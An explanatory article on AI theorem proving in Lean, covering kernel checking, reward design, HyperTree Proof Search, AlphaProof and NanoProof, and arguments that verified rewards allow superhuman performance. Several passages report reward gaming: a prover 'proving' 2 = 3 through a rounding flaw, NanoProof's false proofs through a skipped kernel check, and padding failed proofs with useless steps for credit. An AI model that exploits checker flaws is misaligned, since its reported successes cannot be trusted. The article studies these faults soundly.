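# Formal theorem proving as a case of superhuman AI under perfect verification

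## What a proof checker does and why its verdict can serve as a reward

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Proofs in journals mix symbols with prose and omit steps that a trained reader can fill in, and other mathematicians judge whether the argument holds. A person or an AI system writes a formal proof, which includes every step, with the help of a program called a proof assistant. A small part of that program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof.

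One reason for this exactness is that proofs are hard to referee. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, said they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by machine. The project ran from 2003 to 2014.

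Most AI systems for mathematics now use the proof assistant Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users share a library, Mathlib, which holds about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *Introduction to Lean*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through. A very simple theorem is the easiest way to see what such a certificate means.

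### A small theorem in Lean

If a real number ρ is smaller than 1, then 1 − ρ is greater than 0. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction to Lean for engineers, use this fact as a warm-up:

```
example (ρ : ℝ) (h : ρ < 1) : 0 < 1 - ρ := by
  rw [sub_pos]
  exact h
```

The top line is the statement. The word `example` opens a theorem without a name, the brackets introduce a real number ρ and a hypothesis h that ρ < 1, and the claim follows the colon. After `by` comes the proof. At this point the editor displays the goal, which consists of the available facts and, after the symbol ⊢, whatever remains to be proved:

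ρ : ℝ, h : ρ < 1 ⊢ 0 < 1 − ρ

The two indented lines are tactics, commands that transform the goal. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") uses a Mathlib theorem named `sub_pos`, which states that for all real numbers a and b, 0 < a − b holds exactly when b < a. Lean matches this to the goal with a = 1 and b = ρ, and the goal becomes ρ < 1. The new goal is identical to the hypothesis h, so `exact h` closes it, and the editor displays "No goals". A more powerful tactic, `linarith`, which looks for proofs from linear inequalities, closes the original goal in one step.

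After Lean reports "No goals", the kernel still has to check the proof. The tactics have built a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. In that logic every statement is a type, in the sense in which programmers say 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. Tactics can therefore be large and complex, and even contain bugs, without much danger. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst result of a bug in a tactic is a confusing error message. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives an example of a rejected proof. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. Someone who tries to prove that 3 is odd by offering k = 2 gets an error immediately, because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. Lean rejects the proof even though the statement is true.

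The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones: statements that imply each other are equal, one may pick an element from any non-empty type, and elements linked by a chosen relation become equal once grouped by that relation. Users can add more, including false ones. *Axioms*, in the Lean Language Reference, proves that 2 = 5 from a single false axiom. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it tracks which axioms each proof uses, and one command prints the list. The list also shows whether a proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports finding only the three standard axioms in that proof.

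The reader also has to trust the file's definitions. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of multiplication. If the file's definition of it is wrong, even a flawless proof about the defined operation does not establish anything about products. Some mismatches are deliberate and harmless. For instance, Lean sets y/0 equal to 0, so a theorem that involves division may need an explicit hypothesis that the divisor is not zero.

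People still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on to check that it means what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give a complicated formula the name `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever the formula means. This is much less reading than the proof would require. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line, and specialists had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed.

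### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

A program checks a formal proof by testing each step against the rules, so the time it takes depends on the proof's length and any calculations in it, not on how deep the theorem is. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one recent kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the Riemann proof, which has 175,187 files, in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, building that proof from its source code, which includes running the tactics that produce the proof terms, took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. That is still much less than the four years the Kepler referees spent.

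Unlike checking a proof, searching for one may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. A program can list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and an observer cannot tell a hopeless search from a slow one. No general procedure can compute in advance how long to search either, because searching up to that limit would settle whether a proof exists, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible in general.

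Suppose, though, that somebody guarantees a proof of 20 steps. The search is now finite, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 50 plausible tactics at each step, the number of candidate proofs is

50²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10³³.

A computer that tested a billion candidate proofs per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to test them all, more than twenty million times the age of the universe. Checking one candidate means checking 20 steps. Adding a twenty-first step multiplies the number of candidates by 50 but adds only one step to each check.

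This count is rough. It overstates the difficulty in that many sequences fail at an early step, so a search can discard them in bulk, and most theorems have more than one proof. But 50 tactics per step is low, since `rw` alone can take any of Mathlib's many equations and equivalences as its argument. The arithmetic still shows the value of good guesses. If something could narrow the 50 tactics to the best two at each step without losing the proof, 2²⁰ candidates would remain, about a million, and a computer can test those. Training tries to supply guesses of this kind.

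Mathematicians have not proved that finding a proof is harder than checking one in every sense. For proofs of limited length, the question is a form of the unsolved P versus NP problem, which Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes as whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, and no known method finds long proofs quickly in general.

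### Three sources of reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and score. The system produces an output, a person or a program returns a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Nobody needs to supply a model answer. In symbols, a system with parameters θ produces output y for problem x with probability π_θ(y | x), the reward is r(x, y), and training tries to raise the average

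J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

over problems and outputs. In theorem proving, x can be a formal statement and y a candidate proof, with r equal to 1 if the kernel accepts y as a proof of x and 0 if it does not. J is then simply the share of attempts that succeed. The procedure raises r whatever r happens to measure, and it needs a very large number of attempts, so the judge has to be both accurate and cheap.

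For most of what language models write, the obvious source of reward is a person who scores the output or picks the better of two. This works only when the rater can tell good from bad, which soon becomes difficult in mathematics. Referees used to get some help from style, because weak mathematicians usually wrote weak papers and stressed the wrong things. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI "has broken that signal" because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. If raters reward what looks convincing, training produces more of it. Experts also have too little time to score millions of attempts.

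Because ratings are scarce, developers train a second network to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. This network can score millions of outputs, but it reproduces the raters' mistakes and adds its own. Where it overrates some kind of bad output, training makes that output more common. Tao's remark that AI systems with a goal to reach "will cheat like crazy" applies here with some force, since the goal is a high score from another network.

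When a kernel checks the proof, the reward depends only on the proof term and the statement, so polished prose does not raise it. The prover can produce thousands of bad arguments on the way to a good one because only those that pass the check count, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. Nor does anyone have to trust the prover. In *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean suits AI because it separates a small trusted kernel from untrusted proofs.

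The kernel's verdict still has drawbacks as a reward. A proof with one gap in a thousand steps scores 0, the same as gibberish, even though a human referee would see that it was nearly finished. A person or program must also first write the problem in Lean, and much of mathematics, along with nearly everything outside it, has no such formal version.

### What "perfect verification" covers

Verification is perfect if the checker accepts no false proof and checking takes little computation, however hard the theorem is. This last condition separates a kernel from a referee, whose judgement gets less reliable as the material gets harder. The kernel applied the same rules to 17 million lines as it applies to the three lines about ρ. Real software only approaches the ideal of accepting no false proof. After AI systems helped to find faults in Lean's kernel in 2026, its developers added further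 kernels, one of them with a formal proof of its own consistency.

The guarantee runs in one direction only. When the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true and another proof may succeed.

A proof checker cannot judge whether the formal statement is the right one, which people must decide by reading it, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but nobody would publish that. If a system in training could choose its own theorems, it could collect the full reward forever by proving such sums, so something other than the checker has to determine which problems it works on.

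The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much a Lean proof adds in practice. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise mathematics, notes that three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. Three is a small number, and the same post insists that AI-written Lean code needs tests of its own before anyone relies on it. But a kernel would catch a sign error, which a reader can easily miss.

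### Three senses of "superhuman"

The Lean community's guide describes Lean as able to verify proofs "at a superhuman level". That is true of the checker, just as a pocket calculator is, in a modest way, superhuman at arithmetic. When "superhuman" refers to the AI system that writes the proofs, it can mean three things, and a single result need not be superhuman in all three senses.

An AI system may be faster than people. Since 2024 Buzzard has led an effort, on a five-year grant, to formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in eleven days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 30,300 intermediate theorems. The theorem was already known to be true, and Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It demonstrates only speed, at a task that people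 were able to do and were already doing.

An AI system may also solve problems that people could not. The usual evidence is that it solved an open problem, but a problem can stay open because few people have worked on it. Erdős Problem 1196 had been open for 60 years when a 23-year-old using ChatGPT and Lean solved it in a little over 80 minutes of computing time, but we can't tell from its age how many people had tried. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is a better test because specialists had worked on it for decades. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution in September 2026, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that human mathematicians were closing in on a solution at the time. It is therefore more accurate to say that people had not yet solved the problem than that they could not. Credit is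 harder to divide for the Riemann Hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the approach and Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Finally, an AI system may produce work that people cannot check unaided. Alpöge's proof, if printed, would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and he conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Mathematicians find OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript miserable to read, but they can read it, so it is superhuman at most in the sense of solving a problem that people had not solved. The Fermat formalisation, by contrast, is too long for anyone to check by hand but proves a result that was settled long ago.

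A proof that people can't check can sometimes be rewritten as one they can. Within days of the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines of code, which ITHome estimates is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. No mathematician had read that version through when it appeared either, but a determined group could, which was not a realistic prospect for the original. A human rater could only have guessed at a score for the original, and a model trained on human ratings would have had only guesses to learn from, but the proof checker nanoda returned a verdict on it in under half an hour.

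## How search-based provers learn from the checker

Search-based provers use a neural network to suggest the next tactic in a proof. Good suggestions can make a search feasible when it would otherwise take too long. The proof assistant runs the suggested tactics, and the proofs that pass become training data for the network. The improved network then finds proofs it missed before, and the system trains on those too.

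The method comes from board games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training its network on the results. Theorem proving has no opponent, but a kernel determines whether a proof attempt succeeded as clearly as the rules of chess determine who won.

### HyperTree Proof Search

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) adapted AlphaZero's search to proofs. They give several reasons why the search does not carry over directly. A chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, but a tactic can take any expression as an argument, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. A weak chess move need not lose the game, but a bad tactic can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, and any further search on that goal is wasted. A tactic can also split a goal into several subgoals,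 and the prover has to prove all of them.

The system uses a policy and a critic, which share one network of 600 million parameters. The policy takes a goal and writes tactics for it, each with a probability. The critic takes a goal and estimates the probability that the search can prove it.

The search builds a tree with the theorem at its root. In each round it starts at the root and, at every goal g it reaches, picks the tactic t with the highest score:

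score(g, t) = Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

Here P(t | g) is the policy's probability for tactic t at goal g, N(g, t) is the number of times the search has picked that tactic, and N(g) is the total for all tactics at that goal. Q(g, t) is the average value the tactic has led to so far, and c is a constant. The second term is large for tactics that the policy gives a high probability and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as a tactic's count grows, so the average value gradually outweighs the policy's probability. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search continues into all of them at once. It ends at a set of unexplored goals, and proving them all would prove the theorem.

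Next, the policy writes tactics for each unexplored goal and Lean runs them. Lean rejects some, and the others either create new subgoals or prove the goal outright. The search then gives each of these goals a value v: 1 if a tactic proved it, 0 if every tactic failed, and the critic's estimate otherwise. A goal that depends on subgoals g₁, g₂ and so on gets the product of their values,

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × …

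because the prover needs all of them. The product is the right probability only if the subgoals' chances are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. The search passes these values up to the root, updates Q for every tactic on the way, and starts the next round.

### A search worked by hand

One of their examples is the theorem that, for natural numbers, n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. Suppose the policy proposes two tactics, `cases k` with probability 0.6 and `induction k` with probability 0.4. `cases k` splits the goal into the case k = 0 and the case k = k′ + 1. `induction k` makes the same split but also supplies the claim for k′ as a hypothesis in the second case. Let c be 1, and let an untried tactic have Q = 0.5, as in the published method. The probabilities and the critic's estimates are invented.

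| Round | Score of `cases k` | Score of `induction k` | Choice | Value passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | `cases k` | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | `induction k` | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 | 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98 | `induction k` | 1 × 1 = 1 |

In round 1 all counts are zero, so the scores tie, and the search takes the tactic the policy ranks highest, `cases k`. The subgoal n + 0 ≤ m + 0 is the hypothesis n ≤ m, so `exact` proves it. The other subgoal is as hard as the original theorem, and the critic gives it 0.2.

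Because of this low value, the search switches to `induction k` in round 2. The tactic's subgoal for k = 0 is the same as before and already has a proof. For the other subgoal, the policy proposes a rewrite with the Mathlib theorem that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. Lean accepts the rewrite, which leaves n + k′ ≤ m + k′ to prove, and the critic gives this new subgoal a value of 0.7. In round 3 the search follows the same path to that subgoal, which is the induction hypothesis, so `exact` proves it and the theorem is finished.

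### Training on finished searches

After a successful search, the system trains the policy on the goal-tactic pairs in the shortest proof it found. The example yields four pairs, and `cases k` is in none of them, so the policy will tend to give it a lower probability for similar goals. The critic's training target is 1 for goals with a proof and 0 for goals where every tactic failed. For goals that stayed open after many visits, the target is the average value Q of the best tactic. The machines that run the searches load the latest network every five minutes. A random network would never write a valid tactic, so the policy first trains on mathematics papers and human-written formal proofs.

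Lample and colleagues also tried a critic with a target of 0 for every goal without a proof. On Equations, a small test language for mathematical identities, the system solved 63.1% of the identities with this critic, 65.6% with no critic, and 78.1% with a critic trained on the averages. The target of 0 did worse than no critic because it treated a failed search as strong evidence that a goal is unprovable, when it is only weak evidence.

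The main results were on Metamath, a bare formal language whose only rule is substitution. OpenAI's earlier prover, GPT-f, had proved 56.5% of a held-out set of theorems. HyperTree Proof Search reached 65.4% with a network trained only on human proofs, and 82.6% after training on its own searches. The 82.6% figure somewhat overstates the system's ability, because it had practised on those same statements, though without seeing their proofs. On theorems it had not seen, training on its own searches raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 72.4% with 32 attempts each. More attempts alone do not explain the gain, because with the same number of attempts, a network that stopped learning levelled off at 66%, while the one that kept learning exceeded 74%.

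In Lean, the system was tested on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses. It solved 41.0% of the test half with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f. These scores are now out of date, but later search-based provers kept the same design.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, ran this kind of loop on a far larger supply of problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind pretrained it on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), then trained it on 300,000 pairs of goal and tactic from Mathlib, according to the paper's supplement.

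Reinforcement learning needs many more problems than people have written in Lean, so the AlphaProof team built an autoformalisation system on Google's language model Gemini. The system translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It supplied only the statements, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs.

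AlphaProof searches for either a proof or a disproof of each statement, and half of its attempts go to disproofs. It samples six tactics at a time. The network trains on a store of up to 60 million pairs of goal and tactic from successful searches. A tenth of the training data still comes from Mathlib.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. A finished proof gets a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, so shallower proofs score higher. The proof in the worked example has four tactics, but its longest branch has three (`induction`, the rewrite and `exact`), so its reward is −3. With this reward, the critic predicts how many steps are left instead of a probability. When a tactic creates several subgoals, AlphaProof passes the value of the hardest one up the tree, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's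 notes on a blog post by AlphaProof co-author Julian Schrittwieser. HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the subgoals' values instead. Using the hardest subgoal suits a reward based on depth, because a tree is as deep as its deepest branch.

The proofs can be very short. A problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

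(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof uses two tactics. One introduces the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The other calls `nlinarith`, which searches for proofs of nonlinear inequalities, with hints that include the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. Choosing those hints is most of the difficulty, and no fixed list of tactics would contain them.

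AlphaProof needed a great deal of computing, more of it for translating the problems than for learning to solve them. Kripner and Straka put the totals at 10 TPU-days for pretraining, 100,000 for translation and 80,000 for reinforcement learning (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

### Why a mistranslated problem does little harm

The translator made many mistakes, with a first-attempt success rate of 60% according to the DAIR.AI summary. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated problems because the kernel checks each proof against the Lean statement, not the original problem. The mistakes would have been a serious problem if the system had been learning from model answers, because many of the answers would have belonged to a different question.

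Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x/x = 1 for every non-zero real number x, and the translator leaves out "non-zero". Lean sets 0/0 equal to 0, so the translated statement is false. AlphaProof cannot prove it, but x = 0 gives a short disproof. The kernel accepts the disproof, and the network trains on a correct argument about a statement that differs from the original problem.

Mistranslations are still harmful. Some make a problem trivial, and others give it contradictory hypotheses, from which anything can be proved. A network trained on many such statements could learn to look for contradictions instead of doing mathematics. AlphaProof limits the damage by almost never returning to statements it proves every time, and by dropping those it has disproved.

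Mistranslated problems are tolerable only in training. When someone wants a particular problem solved, a valid proof of a different statement doesn't help. People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

### Problems that give no signal

A prover trains on the proofs it finds. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no proof to train on, and the next attempt has much the same chance of success as the last. A prover that solves a problem once in a million attempts on average has about a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

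One of HyperTree Proof Search's training sets had 327 competition-style statements without proofs. After one day, the system had tried each statement about 250 times on average and solved 110. After six more days, it had solved only 139 in total. Lample and colleagues concluded that existing collections of problems would probably not be enough, and that provers would need a way to generate new theorems.

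One remedy is a curriculum, an order of training that concentrates on problems at the edge of the prover's ability. AlphaProof attempts each statement eight times before judging its difficulty. After that, it gives a statement it has neither proved nor disproved a tenth of the normal weight when choosing what to try next. A statement it has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth. Hard statements also get longer searches. The first search runs 250 simulations (rounds like those in the table above), and each failure increases that number by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, reached after 27 failures.

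A curriculum helps only if the collection contains problems of intermediate difficulty. For a single hard problem, AlphaProof creates them. In test-time reinforcement learning, it generates up to millions of variants of the problem and runs the training loop on them until it solves the original. For example, a variant of the 2020 inequality might have two numbers instead of four: if a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1, then (a + 2b) · aᵃ · bᵇ < 1. The same inequality between means proves this version and leaves much less algebra to do afterwards. A network that has learned to use that inequality on the variant is more likely to try it on the original.

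The idea was unusual at the time. Jason Rute (2024) wrote on Lean's forum that he knew of only one earlier paper, on the TacticZero system, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

The supplement gives AlphaProof's solve rates on past problems from the IMO and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Each column is for a different amount of computing per problem, with search alone in the first two and test-time reinforcement learning added in the last two.

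| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
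| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Longer search alone did little in some subjects. In IMO algebra, 360 times as much computing added about 8 percentage points. A further hundredfold increase, to 50 TPU-days with variants, added almost 15. This suggests that the variants helped but does not prove it, because the table has no figures for 50 TPU-days of search alone. In Putnam geometry, the solve rate was lower after test-time training than before. Combinatorics improved little, and AlphaProof solved only a fifth of the IMO combinatorics problems even at 500 TPU-days per problem.

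### The 2024 Olympiad

The same pattern appeared at the 2024 IMO. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. With each problem worth seven points, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

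The systems had far more time than the contestants, who get two sessions of four and a half hours each. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. During those days, AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems.

AlphaProof also had help finding what to prove. Several problems, such as finding all pairs (a, b) with some property, ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean statement has to contain the answer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on Lean's forum, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, suggest hundreds of candidate answers, which included the correct one for every such problem. AlphaProof could then rule out wrong candidates by disproving them, but the candidates came from outside the loop.

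### What a small open system can do

Google DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of its performance depended on scale. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof to make this kind of prover reproducible, and released everything needed to rebuild it. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated problems. The reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four GPUs.

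NanoProof solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each. HyperTree Proof Search had solved 41.0% with 64 attempts and, by Kripner and Straka's estimate, about 90 times as much computing. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different versions of Lean and of the benchmark. AlphaProof used tens of thousands of times as much computing as NanoProof, but it solves olympiad problems, which NanoProof cannot. NanoProof is also far from the best open result on miniF2F, and large language models that write whole proofs score up to 99.6%, the figure for Seed-Prover. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search could compete with these models using the same amount of computing.

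NanoProof gets some of its efficiency from removing useless tactics. In one run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics only led back to a goal that the search had already reached on the same path, and the system discards these. It also shortens proofs before training on them, by deleting tactics and checking whether the proof still works. This shortened 59% of proofs with more than one tactic. One 30-tactic proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank to three tactics, because the other 27 were valid but unnecessary.

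Such loops also learn from a checker's faults. Early versions of Equations tested equations between constants by approximate arithmetic, and Lample and colleagues' system found a "proof" that 2 = 3. It applied the exponential function twice to both sides, put a minus sign in front of each and applied the exponential once more. This gave two numbers so small that the computer rounded both to zero and accepted them as equal. With such tricks the system could "prove" any statement. NanoProof found 12 false proofs because the interface between its search and Lean originally skipped the kernel's check. Kripner and Straka added a check after each tactic and also run every finished proof through Lean separately.

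### Credit for single steps

Much of the difficulty with unsolved problems comes from scoring a proof as a whole. But besides success or failure, Lean reports the tactic at which a proof first goes wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns this information into a reward. Its 7-billion-parameter models write a whole proof at once, without tree search.

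Their starting point is a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same theorem. Each attempt has a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method adjusts the model in proportion to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where both statistics are for the group. If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful proof gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The −0.58 applies to every part of a failed proof, even if nine of its ten tactics were sound. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from any of them.

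Kim and Yun add a second term for each tactic. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score d₁, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score d₂. The later tactics count as faulty because the model wrote them on the basis of a broken proof. Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean reward from each score and apply the result to the tactic's first token. Suppose, for example, that d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is −0.2. The model can then still learn from four failed attempts, because training makes the tactics before each error more likely and the faulty ones less likely.

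The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, STP-Lean rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, and a second model rose from 57.2% to 57.8%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the second model rose from 17.7% to 18.5%, while STP-Lean stayed at about 19%. These figures compare each model before and after the extra training, so part of the gain may come from the training itself rather than the step scores. But Kim and Yun report that training with step scores worked better than training on whole-proof rewards alone in most settings.

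Lean can accept a tactic that brings the proof no closer to completion, as it did with the 27 useless steps in NanoProof's proof. If d₁ is higher than the group's mean reward, a model that can't prove a theorem can still earn credit by filling its attempt with harmless rewrites. This padding earns nothing if only complete proofs are rewarded.

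## The case that a sound checker lets training pass human ability

AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) take this as an early sign that AI will surpass people by learning from the results of its own attempts. David Silver worked on both AlphaZero and AlphaProof, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

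### Human ratings as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores a system's output before anyone knows its effects. For example, a chemist might rate a proposed experiment that nobody has run. They argue that such ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

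Suppose a rater can follow proofs of up to 200 pages, and gives longer proofs the same average score whether they are right or wrong. Training on these scores makes the system more likely to write correct proofs of a length the rater can follow, but it doesn't help with longer ones, where a higher score is unrelated to correctness. The system can therefore improve only as far as the rater can judge. Since referees often recognise proofs they would never have found, the system could still become considerably better than its raters at proving theorems before it stopped improving.

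Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to. AlphaProof's rewards came from Lean, which checked its proofs. Silver and Sutton suggest heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and measurements such as tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than judging the recipe on paper.

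They also argue from history that an AI system trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only experiments could have taken it further. AlphaZero surpassed human players in chess and Go and found strategies that changed how people play.

Silver and Sutton concede that systems like AlphaZero never progressed from games and simulations, which have exact rewards, to open-ended problems. They expect the next generation of systems to do so by combining the breadth of language models with learning from experience. But the successes they describe in most detail, those of AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are in mathematics, so their claims about other fields are mainly forecasts.

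### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei reaches a similar view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on, and formal proof meets most of them.

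| Wei's condition | What it requires | Proofs in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Met, once people accept the formal statement |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Met for ordinary proofs, but the Riemann proof took nanoda almost 28 minutes |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through at once | Met, given enough computers |
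| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution | Met for validity, but the kernel ignores elegance and interest |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Not met, since a proof scores 1 or 0 |

Wei proposes averaging over many examples to address the last difficulty. Averaging ranks provers but does not help with a single hard problem on which every attempt scores 0.

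Wei thinks the conditions matter because a network learns most when it gets many updates that each carry a strong signal. At one check per second, a single computer produces 86,400 results a day, while a two-year diet trial produces one result in total. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, such as by writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program. Translating a problem into Lean is this kind of preparation, because Lean's kernel can then check any number of attempted proofs.

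As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore cover few tasks that are hard to verify, so they cannot show how much worse AI would do on those tasks.

AlphaProof's results count against a strict reading of the law. The same kernel checks proofs in algebra and combinatorics, so the two subjects are equally verifiable, yet AlphaProof did far better at algebra. Verifiability makes training possible, but other properties of a subject also affect how well training works.

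### The argument in steps

Neither paper sets the argument out formally. With the claims about mathematics kept apart from the rest, it runs as follows.

1. Human ratings can improve a system only as far as raters can tell better work from worse. (Any field.)
2. A sound checker accepts no invalid proof, however hard the theorem and however strange the argument. (Mathematics.)
3. With such a checker as the source of reward, more search and more training keep yielding proofs the system could not find before, and progress does not stall at or below the human level. (Mathematics.)
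4. Training against a proof checker can therefore take a system past the best human mathematicians. (Conclusion for mathematics, from 2 and 3.)
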